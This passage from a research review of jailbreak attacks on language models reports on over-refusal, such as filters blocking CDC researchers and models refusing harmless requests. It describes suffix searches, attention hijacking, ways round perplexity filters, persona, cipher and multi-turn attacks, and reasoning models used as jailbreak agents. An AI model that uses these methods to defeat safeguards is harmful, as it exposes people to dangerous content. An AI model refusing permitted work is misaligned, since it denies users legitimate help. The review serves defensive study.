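Here r is the refusal direction and h is the model's activity at the last token of the prompt, summed over layers. The first term rewards the wanted reply, y, and the second penalises activity along the refusal direction. The best value of β was 0.75. The researchers set y to the answer the model gave when they suppressed the refusal direction by hand, which worked slightly better than a standard opening.

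With a separate suffix for each request, IRIS raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 2% to 58%. The researchers tuned the layer, β and the target for the best result, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 56 percentage points. The result supports their view that a universal suffix works by turning off a general refusal mechanism. It does not prove that ordinary GCG suffixes work that way, because IRIS specifically searches for suffixes that turn off this mechanism.

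### Suffixes and attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how ordinary GCG suffixes work inside the model. They made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, optimizing each for a single request. They then combined each suffix with 741 harmful requests, which gave almost 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Universal suffixes therefore appeared by accident here too, but few were strong.

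The study examines attention, the part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark the start of the assistant's turn. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, almost all of 1,000 successful attacks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text only sometimes had this effect.

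The suffix does more than produce the agreeable opening. When the researchers wrote that opening into the reply themselves and blocked the same connection again, more than 60% of the attacks still failed for most suffixes. In the reverse experiment, they copied the attention output at the fixed tokens from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same requests, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

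To measure how much a suffix contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. Let a be everything that attention adds at the last fixed token in one layer, and let s be the part that comes from the suffix. The score is

D = (s · a) / (a · a)

and the scores of all tokens add up to 1. If a is (2, 0) and s is (1.5, 0.5), the suffix has a score of 3/4, or 0.75. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, including handwritten instructions to cooperate, while the harmful request itself contributed very little. That would help to explain why the model fails to refuse. At the point where the reply begins, its internal activity contains little trace of what the user asked for.

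Suffixes with higher scores also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was a moderate 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest, and many suffixes departed from the trend. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at prompts the model refused, so a high score is not just a side effect of a successful attack.

Changing the attention directly gives better evidence of cause. The researchers added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the fixed tokens to the suffix, still using one request per search. This raised the share of requests on which an average suffix worked from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5 1.5B. They also reduced the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the fixed tokens to a tenth of their strength. On sets of 1,500 prompts, attack success fell from 60%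 to 9% on Gemma 2, to 16% on Qwen2.5 and to 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most about two points.

As a defence, this is promising but unproven. The prompts came from searches against the unmodified models, and an attacker with the weights could search again with the weakened links in place. Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured only the size of the suffix's contribution, not whether it pushes activity away from the refusal direction, which would connect their explanation to Huang's.

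### What the search costs

GCG needs a great deal of computation. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, put the original attack at 513,000 model evaluations, five to six orders of magnitude more than attacks on image classifiers. This corresponds to 512 tests and one gradient per step, for 500 steps on two models. A search over several requests takes more computation because each swap must be tested on every request included so far. Making 50 separate suffixes and keeping the best, as Huang and colleagues did, takes about as much computation as one search over 50 requests.

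Almost all of the computation goes into testing swaps. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the operations in a version of GCG that tests 128 swaps per step. They counted the gradient as three more runs of the model, so it accounts for about 2% of the search's computation. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction that is based on the model's internal activity and takes less computation, but at these settings even a prediction that took no computation would reduce the total only slightly.

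Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared GCG with handwritten templates on three sizes of Qwen2.5, using 200 harmful requests and at most ten steps. They measured how many trillions of operations per request each attack needed to succeed on half the requests.

| Model size | GCG, computation | Templates, computation | GCG, success in ten steps | Templates, success in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
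| 0.5 billion | 20 | 8 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 13 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 23 | 73% | 94% |

The researchers conclude that larger models are much better protected against GCG than against templates. The success rates partly support this, but the twentyfold rise in the compute GCG needs is mostly due to model size. The largest model has about 15 times as many weights as the smallest, so each step takes about 15 times as much compute.

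Ten steps is also a very short search. By the paper's formula, one step on the 7B model takes roughly 150 to 220 trillion operations, so GCG reached 50% after an average of two or three steps. At most three of the 20 tokens had changed by then, and the rest were still the exclamation marks that the search starts with. Many of those requests would probably have worked with almost any suffix, or with another try. The figures are weak evidence of what a full search of 500 steps would achieve or how much compute it would take.

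The same caution applies to a result about safety training. An attack that rewrites the request in ordinary language succeeded 98% of the time against the standard version of Qwen3 4B and 75% of the time against a version with extra safety training. GCG's success rate, however, rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the extra training did not prepare the model for gibberish because it used only natural-language attacks.

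### Filters for improbable text

GCG's prompts are easy to spot because they contain gibberish. A common filter measures perplexity, which is the exponential of the average −log p per token, where p is the probability a model gives the token. If every token in a text has a probability of 1/50, the text has a perplexity of 50. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a median perplexity of 29,885 for GCG suffixes.

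Jain and colleagues set a filter's limit at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench. The filter caught essentially all the GCG prompts on five models, but it also blocked about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked the text in windows of ten tokens. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics are naturally improbable text, which is a reason to expect such false alarms. In Google's tests for that paper, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable attacks and poorly against readable ones.

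An attacker who knows about the filter can adapt to it. Jain and colleagues added a perplexity term to GCG's loss, but optimizing for both aims at once proved difficult. As they increased the weight on perplexity, the attack soon became no more effective than a plain request. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens was the best compromise. This attack succeeded 52% of the time, but only 32% of those prompts got past the windowed filter. They concluded that filters might protect language models better than they had protected image classifiers.

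In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) used a simpler adaptation and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They kept GCG's loss unchanged and allowed only token swaps that pass the filter. The filter checks how common each pair of neighbouring tokens is, using counts from a trillion tokens of text. It stopped unadapted GCG, but the adapted version succeeded 24% of the time on average across ten models, compared with 28% for ordinary GCG without a filter.

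The two studies disagree partly because their filters differ in strictness. Boreiko and colleagues set theirs to accept 99.9% of natural text, while Jain and colleagues' filter rejected up to a tenth of harmless instructions. A strict filter may well stop GCG, but few companies would accept that many false alarms.

Another weakness of GCG suffixes is that they depend on their exact wording. The SmoothLLM defence makes small random changes to the prompt before the model processes it. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that this cut GCG's success rate to below 1%.

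### BEAST and other fluent attacks

An attacker can build the suffix from likely text instead of repairing gibberish. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAST, a method that does this without gradients. It still needs the model's token probabilities to propose tokens and score the results.

BEAST writes the suffix from left to right. With a width of 15, it keeps 15 partial suffixes at each step and samples 15 next tokens for each from the target model's probabilities. It scores the resulting 225 candidates by how probable each makes an agreeable opening to the model's reply, and keeps the best 15. A 40-token suffix takes about 8,800 tests, compared with 256,000 for a full GCG run. A larger width raises the success rate but makes the text slower to produce and less readable.

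BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests to Vicuna 7B within one minute per request on a single graphics processor. A perplexity filter reduced the success rate to 70%. On Llama 2, BEAST succeeded on only 9% of requests. Its success rates on Guanaco, Falcon and Pythia were 99% or 100%, but those models answered at least 93% of requests without an attack, so there was little safety training to defeat. BEAST can also make universal suffixes. Suffixes that were each found using ten requests worked on 84% of 80 new requests to Vicuna 7B and 68% with Vicuna 13B.

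BEAST did much worse in the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, averaging 10% success with or without their filter. On Vicuna 13B it reached 32%, compared with the 82% that Sadasivan and colleagues had reported for one-minute attacks. The tests differed in difficulty, because Sadasivan and colleagues counted a success if any of five replies lacked a refusal phrase, while Boreiko and colleagues gave every model a system prompt (developer instructions that precede the conversation) asking for safe behaviour. In the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, adapted GCG beat BEAST on average even with the filter in place.

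The strongest attack there was a third one, which placed the request inside a handwritten template and improved a suffix by random swaps, without using gradients. It succeeded 82% of the time after adapting to the filter. Gradients are evidently not essential, though the template may account for much of the attack's success.

BEAST, like the search used by Wallace and colleagues, can serve other goals if the attacker changes the objective. Sadasivan and colleagues used it to find suffixes that make a model's own replies as improbable as possible, and attached them to questions that people often answer wrongly. Human raters found that wrong answers rose from 37% to 52% on Vicuna 7B and from 41% to 53% on Llama 2. Llama 2 had largely resisted the jailbreak version, but training a model to refuse does not protect its accuracy. A third objective, meant to help detect whether a text was in the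 training data, had a much smaller effect, raising one standard detector's average score from 58.6 to 59.9, where 50 is chance.

Newer methods combine fluent text with higher success rates. The suffixes in *Logit-Gap Steering* have a median perplexity of 23, far below the limit of 1,000 in the filter it tested. Low perplexity gives no advantage against defences that judge what a prompt means. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) uses suffixes designed to read coherently and reports success on 88% of 98 harmful requests with Llama 3 8B, 94% with Qwen2.5 7B and 98% with Mistral 7B. To save computation, it tested only its own attack on the full set of requests, so these figures do not show how much the attack improves on GCG under the same conditions.

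## Jailbreak prompts tested on chat models and deployed services

Most people who attack a chatbot cannot see its weights, so they write a prompt, read the reply and try something else. Researchers have tested many such attacks on commercial models, with success rates from zero to nearly 100%. Much of that range comes from differences between models, but some reflects how hard the testers tried.

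### Attacks that need only a chat window

In a persona attack, the attacker asks the model to play a character who has no rules, or to write fiction in which someone explains the forbidden subject. Some attackers change only the stated purpose of the request, for example by presenting it as research or teaching.

An encoding attack rewrites the request in a form that the model can read but that looks unlike ordinary text, such as a simple cipher or Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Translating the request into a language that is rare in the training data works similarly.

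In a many-example attack, the prompt contains invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the attacker's real request. The earlier calculation with a safe and a harmful mode describes this attack. Some services let software submit the full conversation history, so an attacker can also present the invented answers as the model's own earlier replies.

Gradual escalation spreads the request over several turns. The attacker starts with a harmless question, and each later message asks for slightly more and builds on what the model has already written. None of the messages has to look harmful by itself.

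Random variation methods like Best-of-N change superficial features of a request, such as its spelling or capitalization, and resubmit it until one version works. They take no skill but may need thousands of tries.

### Two proposed causes

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails against jailbreak prompts. They call the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some harmful requests in forms it never learned to refuse.

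One attack based on competing objectives tells the model to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is very unlikely after such an opening. GCG searches for a suffix that produces this kind of opening, whereas here the attacker asks for it directly. Another attack forbids apologies, warnings and the usual words of refusal, which makes a compliant opening more likely.

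Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on three commercial models, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. They read the replies themselves and counted those that answered the request, without checking whether the answers were correct. The table shows some of the results.

| Attack | Proposed cause | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | None | 3% | 0% |
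| Agreeable opening | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral greeting as opening | None (control) | 6% | 0% |
| Ban on refusal wording | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | None (control) | 0% | 0% |
| Popular role-play prompt | Competing objectives | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 for request and reply | Mismatched generalization | 34% | 38% |
| Combination of several methods | Both | 94% | 81% |

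The two controls resemble the attacks above them but do not push the model towards compliance. They did much worse, which suggests that the content of the instructions matters and an unusual prompt is not enough. However, the numbers are small, and on GPT-4 the agreeable opening worked on seven requests and the neutral greeting on two.

The Base64 results fit the second cause well. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave harmful answers to only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 could read Base64 but apparently had not learned to refuse harmful requests in it. On GPT-4, encoding only the request worked 9% of the time, encoding only the reply 6%, and encoding both 34%. Wei and colleagues infer that a model replying in plain text can still stop complying because of what it has written so far, and that encoding the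 reply makes this less likely.

Combinations of jailbreak methods were the strongest attacks. The combination in the table also worked on 93% of 317 new requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. An attacker who could choose the best of 28 methods for each request would have succeeded on all 32 original requests with either model.

Role-play attacks succeeded 0% of the time on Claude, probably because the model was trained against that particular attack. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, and the protection did not help against Base64 attacks.

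Competing objectives best explain attacks that use personas or false purposes, and mismatched generalization best explains those that use ciphers or rare languages. Persona and cipher attacks also differ in how well they transfer between models. Many-example attacks seem to exploit mainly competing objectives, because pretraining favours continuing the examples' pattern. Mismatched generalization may also contribute if very long prompts are rare in safety training.

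Wei and colleagues left attacks over several turns as an open question. Both causes could contribute to these attacks' success, since each compliant reply makes another more probable, and safety training may include few conversations that turn harmful gradually. Randomly varying a request may move it away from the examples used in safety training, but some of this method's success comes from repeated attempts alone, and neither cause is needed to explain that.

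The evidence for both causes is indirect, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect the models or their training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model resists when each is used alone. This test may not separate the two causes, because a combined prompt can also contain more instructions that compete with refusal.

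### Reasoning models as attackers

The attacks described so far require a person to devise the persona or cipher. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, used reasoning models to devise the attacks instead. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it replies, and it can plan its attack in those steps because the target model does not see them.

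The study, published in *Nature Communications*, used four attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Each attacker received written instructions on how to conduct a jailbreak. It then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets about each of 70 harmful goals, on subjects such as cybercrime and weapons, for a total of 25,200 messages. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5. Only a score of 5, for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a jailbreak.

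The reported success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 goals. A goal counted as a success if any of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced at least one reply with the top score, so each goal had 360 chances. Individual replies received the top score far less often, from 2.3% for drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime. These percentages understate the attack's strength because many replies answered greetings and other harmless early messages.

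Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one of the nine targets on 90% of the goals, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to at least one attacker on 90% of the goals, GPT-4o on 61%, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini on 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3% (two goals).

The conversations clearly mattered, because when the researchers sent the goals as plain requests, no target gave top-scoring answers to more than about 4% of them. The models ran without random sampling, so repeating the requests would probably have changed little.

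Hagendorff and colleagues also conclude that the attackers' reasoning ability was essential, but the evidence for this is weaker. They tried one attacker without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, on ten goals, and only 4 of 900 replies received the top score. But the average harm score in that test was 0.89, higher than the 0.55 for Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Reasoning ability is therefore not sufficient for a successful attack, and testing one model without it cannot show that it is necessary.

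The attackers were also less autonomous than the title suggests. They failed when their instructions contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target, and most of their persuasion strategies came from the longer instructions. The most common strategies were flattery and rapport, which appeared in 85% of the attackers' messages, followed by educational framing in 69% and hypothetical situations in 66%. Most of these appeal to the target's training to be helpful, as competing objectives would predict.

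The researchers describe an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at defeating other models' safety training. This is closer to a forecast than a finding, because the study did not measure how success changes with the attacker's capability. There is also evidence that an attacker need not be very capable in general. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes attacker models with only a billion weights that other researchers trained to jailbreak much larger models.

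### Single prompts and conversations

In *Proprietary Problems*, published in May 2026, Cisco security researchers Conley and Chang compared single prompts with conversations on a larger set of 15 commercial models. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal.

| Model | Success with single prompts | Success over several turns |
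|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |

Across all 15 models, jailbreaks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time with a single prompt and 8% to 88% of the time over several turns. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate over several turns by 45 percentage points.

Conley and Chang argue that a low success rate for single-prompt attacks is a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks in conversation, and the table supports them. How much of each gap comes from the conversation itself is less clear. Amazon's three Nova models resisted conversations better than single prompts, one of them by 35 points. Extra turns should not weaken an attack, since the attacker could start with the single prompt. The two tests therefore probably differed in what they asked for, as well as in the number of turns.

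Cisco tested models without the filters and developer instructions of a finished product. In July, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline gives success rates of up to 88%. That matches the highest figure in the May report, which covered many subjects, so it is probably not a success rate for questions about biological weapons.

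### The cost of breaking a commercial service

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the California research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. The researchers tested four leading models in July 2026 through their makers' paid interfaces, so an attack also had to get past any filters the companies had added there.

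One team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, public code and online forums. They included 23 ways of presenting a harmful request, 21 additions such as personas and invented examples, 17 ways of encoding the text or turning it into other media, and 6 follow-up messages. These can form more than 100 million combinations. The team picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

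They tested the combinations on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these domains. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from that domain unless it worked on at least four. The remaining combinations had to work on half of another 24 requests before being tested on all 72.

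| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the tester's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The tester's combinations worked far more often than random ones, but both sets tended to work best on the same models and domains. Across the two weaker models and five domains, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. This suggests that a low-effort random search can find where a model is weak, even if it finds few of the attacks that would work there.

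The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they vary with the method of calculation. The $58 for Grok is the average spent per jailbreak found. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker who wants a single jailbreak and pays to confirm that it is reliable would spend $102 to $206 in four of the five domains. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok or Gemini. The technical report does not support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain.

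Timm and colleagues derive the $14,000 figure from a statistical limit. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, there is 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work. The figure applies only to random search over these building blocks, and someone using a different method might spend much less.

The automated judge's errors probably made the count of jailbreaks too low. When the team compared the judge with human labels on 600 responses, it had counted 2% of the unsuccessful attacks as successful and missed 24% of the successful ones. If the errors were evenly spread, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would be measured at 69%, below the 75% standard. Missed jailbreaks are unlikely to explain the zeros in the table, because people who read 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models found no successful jailbreaks.

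Timm and colleagues tested only attacks that were fixed in advance. They left out methods that adjust a prompt according to the target's replies, because these would have cost too much to run at this scale, but they note that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted a wide range of fixed prompts, which is a weaker result than resisting a determined expert.

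### Hours of expert effort

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, look for new attacks on leading models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break the second. Even so, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every model it had tested.

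The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak. One model took about five hours for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. This difference helps explain why a company can report strong safeguards while users post successful jailbreaks of the same model, since the report and the jailbreaks may concern different subjects.

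Davies attributes the progress to deliberate investment in safeguards, and little of it to models becoming more intelligent. In a public attack competition, more capable models were slightly more resistant to jailbreaks, but a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Wei and colleagues had argued in 2023 that larger models and more data would not fix either of the two causes of jailbreaks they identified.

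The institute's record is consistent with FAR.AI's result, because Davies spoke seven months before the FAR.AI tests, about earlier models, and his team could keep working until an attack succeeded. A rating of "unbroken" depends on how hard testers tried to break the model, and the tests described here range from a single prompt to a full day of expert work. Hours are a rough measure of effort, as Davies says, because they depend on the testers' skill and prior knowledge.

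Outsiders also cannot repeat most of these tests. FAR.AI removed details of successful attacks from its public report, and Hagendorff and colleagues share their attackers' instructions only on request. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but when two teams get different results, readers cannot tell whether it is because they used different attacks.

The services also change over time. Companies block widely circulated prompts, so an attack may stop working only because of its exact wording. For this reason, Timm and colleagues rewrote the public prompts they used. Wei and colleagues collected all their data on each model within six days to limit the effect of updates. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report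 one. Some working attacks may therefore remain unpublished and unfixed.

Vallance (2026), in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, reported in September that the security company Mindgard had jailbroken two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Mindgard's founder said that once the jailbreak worked, the model would discuss any topic and suggest other harmful ones. Moonshot began an internal review. A case like this shows that a safeguard can fail, but it doesn't provide a success rate to compare with those of other models.

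### Separate filters for prompts and replies

A service that relies only on safety training has no protection left once a prompt gets past that training. Many services therefore add separate classifiers. An input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the reply before the user receives it.

The two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed may explain why a separate filter can help. A filter does not have to be helpful or follow the user's instructions, so it has fewer competing objectives for an attacker to exploit. An output filter also does not need to detect the trick in the prompt. It can check the reply for harmful information, which any reply useful to the attacker must contain in some form.

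If a model complies with 5% of harmful requests and a filter independently misses 10% of harmful replies, a harmful reply reaches the user for only 0.5% of harmful requests. But attackers will look for prompts that defeat both. Asking for an encoded reply, for example, may get past the model's training and produce text that the filter cannot decode. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that a safeguard needs to be about as capable as the model it protects.

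Timm and colleagues recommend filters that can decode common ciphers and check the whole conversation. They also suggest monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, which an attacker may find harder to disguise than the final text. Safety classifiers also have weaknesses, so each layer is meant to catch what another misses.

*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a study by Talos, Cisco's threat research group, of prompts written by real attackers. The attackers got past safeguards by dividing a malicious task between separate sessions and by claiming to own the systems involved. Even a filter that checks a whole conversation may miss a task split this way, because each session would contain only harmless-looking parts.

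The leaderboard provides some evidence that layered protection works. Anthropic added classifiers of this kind to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies' models withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's tests. Outsiders cannot tell how much the filters contributed, because they see only that the service did not answer.

Filters also block legitimate work. Constantin reports that Claude refused requests from researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A public health agency and an attacker can ask much the same questions about how a dangerous virus spreads, so a stricter biology filter will tend to block more legitimate requests.

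### Attacks adapted to a defence

Designers often test a new defence with attacks that others developed before it existed. This can make the defence look much stronger than it is, because real attackers will change their methods once the old ones stop working. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account from the start.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and found that stronger attacks adapted to these defences could get past them. An earlier attack of this kind is the version of GCG adapted to a perplexity filter.

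The same concern applies to a defence that Hagendorff and colleagues tried. They added a fixed instruction to every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if any earlier message had sought something harmful. In a test with ten goals and DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only 5 of 900 messages led to a top-scoring reply, and the average harm score was 0.86, compared with 1.84 in the main experiment. The attacker could respond to refusals during the conversation, but the researchers had written its instructions for targets without the added text. An attacker who knew about that text might keep every message harmless enough that the instruction did not apply. The researchers also did not measure whether the added text made the target refuse harmless requests more often.

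An adaptive test that finds no successful attack is better evidence of robustness than a test with old prompts, but the result still depends on the testers' skill and time. Davies says that in two years of testing, his team has answered each improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks, and he expects this to continue wherever attackers are determined enough.

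## Comparing the weaknesses of classifiers and text generators

A chat model sorts requests into those it answers and those it refuses, much as a spam filter sorts email. If a jailbreak is only a mistake in that sorting, two decades of research on attacking classifiers should apply to chat models too. The comparison is fairly accurate for the decision to refuse, but it fails in other ways, mainly because a text generator can classify a request as harmful and still answer it.

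### A classifier inside the chat model

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues propose that safety training creates a classifier inside the network that determines whether the model refuses or complies before the reply begins. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers for each token. If the classification is complete partway through the series, the layers up to that point should be enough to predict the result.

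The researchers first measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests are at each layer. Their measure, the silhouette score, compares a request's average distance to others in its own group, a, with its average distance to the other group, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A request at an average distance of 6 from its own group and 10 from the other has a score of 0.4. A score near zero means the groups overlap. In all four models tested, the average score peaked before the last layer and then fell, perhaps because later layers add information unrelated to safety.

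The next step was to build a surrogate classifier, which is a small stand-in for the one the researchers think the model contains. They kept the first layers of the chat model, discarded the rest, and took the list of numbers h for the prompt's last token. They then trained an output layer to predict whether the full model would refuse:

P(refusal) = σ(A · h + b)

Here A is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ turns any number into a probability. Training changed only A and b. Another small model produced the labels by sorting the full chat model's replies into refusals and compliance. The surrogate therefore learns to copy the chat model's mistakes, such as refusing a harmless question.

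The four models were Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Granite, each with seven or eight billion weights. One set of 1,040 requests combined AdvBench with harmless rewrites of its requests. Another set of 1,000 came from OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Surrogates made from the first fifth of a model's layers reached F1 scores above 80%.

A surrogate might reach that score by learning quirks of one dataset, so the researchers also tested each surrogate on the dataset it had not seen. Gemma's surrogate then needed about half the model's layers, instead of a fifth, to reach an F1 score of 90%. The researchers also ran GCG, the gradient-guided suffix search, on the full models and checked whether the successful prompts worked on the surrogates. The share that worked levelled off only when a surrogate had at least half the layers. For Llama 2, the share then exceeded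 95%, but GCG had rarely succeeded on that model, so the figure comes from 113 prompts on one dataset and 59 on the other.

### Attacking half of a model

The researchers then tested transfer in the opposite direction by running GCG on a surrogate and trying the resulting suffixes on the full chat model. GCG normally raises the probability of one affirmative opening to the response, but here it only had to make the surrogate predict compliance. The table compares the two approaches on Llama 2.

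| | GCG on the full model | GCG on the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the full model | 22% | 70% |
| Time per request | 850 seconds | 350 seconds |
| Graphics memory | 31 GB | 14 GB |

If an input chosen to fool the surrogate also changes what the full model does, that is better evidence for an internal classifier than the two agreeing on ordinary prompts. Agreement is weaker evidence because a trained output layer can find information that the network carries but never uses. If the attack transfers, the full model probably does use that information.

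Attack success improved greatly only on Llama 2. For three of the four models, success peaked above 70% when the surrogate used about 60% of the layers, but direct attacks on Qwen2.5 and Granite already succeeded 88% to 94% of the time. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new objective, which accepts any compliant reply instead of tying the search to one sentence. That fits the earlier finding that GCG's usual target is a poor guide to compliance.

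However, the 70% measures how often refusals disappeared. The researchers counted any reply that their sorting model labelled as compliance, and some of those replies may have been harmless. GCG's usual target restates the request to prevent a change of subject, but the surrogate attack has no such safeguard. A suffix that made the model treat a harmful request as an innocent one would count as a success.

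The researchers also attacked the models to make them refuse harmless requests. This worked 99% of the time on Llama 2, compared with 12% to 22% for making it comply with harmful ones. Even without an attack, Llama 2 refused 42% of the harmless requests from OR-Bench. A classifier with its threshold set far towards refusal would behave the same way. Both kinds of attack worked at least 85% of the time on Qwen2.5, so moving its threshold would only have exchanged one weakness for the other.

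The four models were favourable cases because the researchers chose them for how well they separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Surrogates matched three other models less closely. One was Llama 3.1, whose refusals are harder to detect because Meta had adjusted their tone. Another was a Mistral model with no built-in moderation, and the third had lost dangerous knowledge through training, so it could comply without saying anything harmful. Some developers now train models to give a safe answer instead of an outright refusal, and such answers are hard to classify as either refusal or compliance. Building a surrogate requires the model's weights, so an attacker cannot make one directly from a commercial service.

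### Recognising harm without refusing

Every jailbreak is a misclassification in the sense that the model complied when it should have refused. Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives gives a reason to doubt the more informative claim that the model failed to recognise the request as harmful. A model may detect harm and still follow an instruction that outweighs it.

In *Safety Paradox*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's skill at recognising harm can be a weakness. They describe a single-prompt jailbreak that uses the model's own judgement of what is harmful. Across 30 models with public weights, accuracy at judging harmful requests correlated at 0.80 with the attack's success. The attack almost never worked on older and smaller models that judged poorly, including the Llama 2 family.

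Newer and larger models are better at many things, including following complicated instructions, so the correlation could have other causes. To test their explanation, the researchers used reinforcement learning to change the judgement of four models. They rewarded one version of each model for correct judgements and made another version's judgement worse by giving it random rewards.

| Model | Attack success, original | With better judgement | With worse judgement |
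|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 90% | 24% |
| Falcon3 7B | 20% | 31% | 18% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52% | 57% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83% | 85% | 82% |

All eight changes went in the predicted direction, but most were small. The exception was the damaged version of Llama 3.1, whose accuracy at judging harm fell from 79% to 71%. Its scores on general tests hardly changed, though random rewards may have damaged some other ability that the attack depends on.

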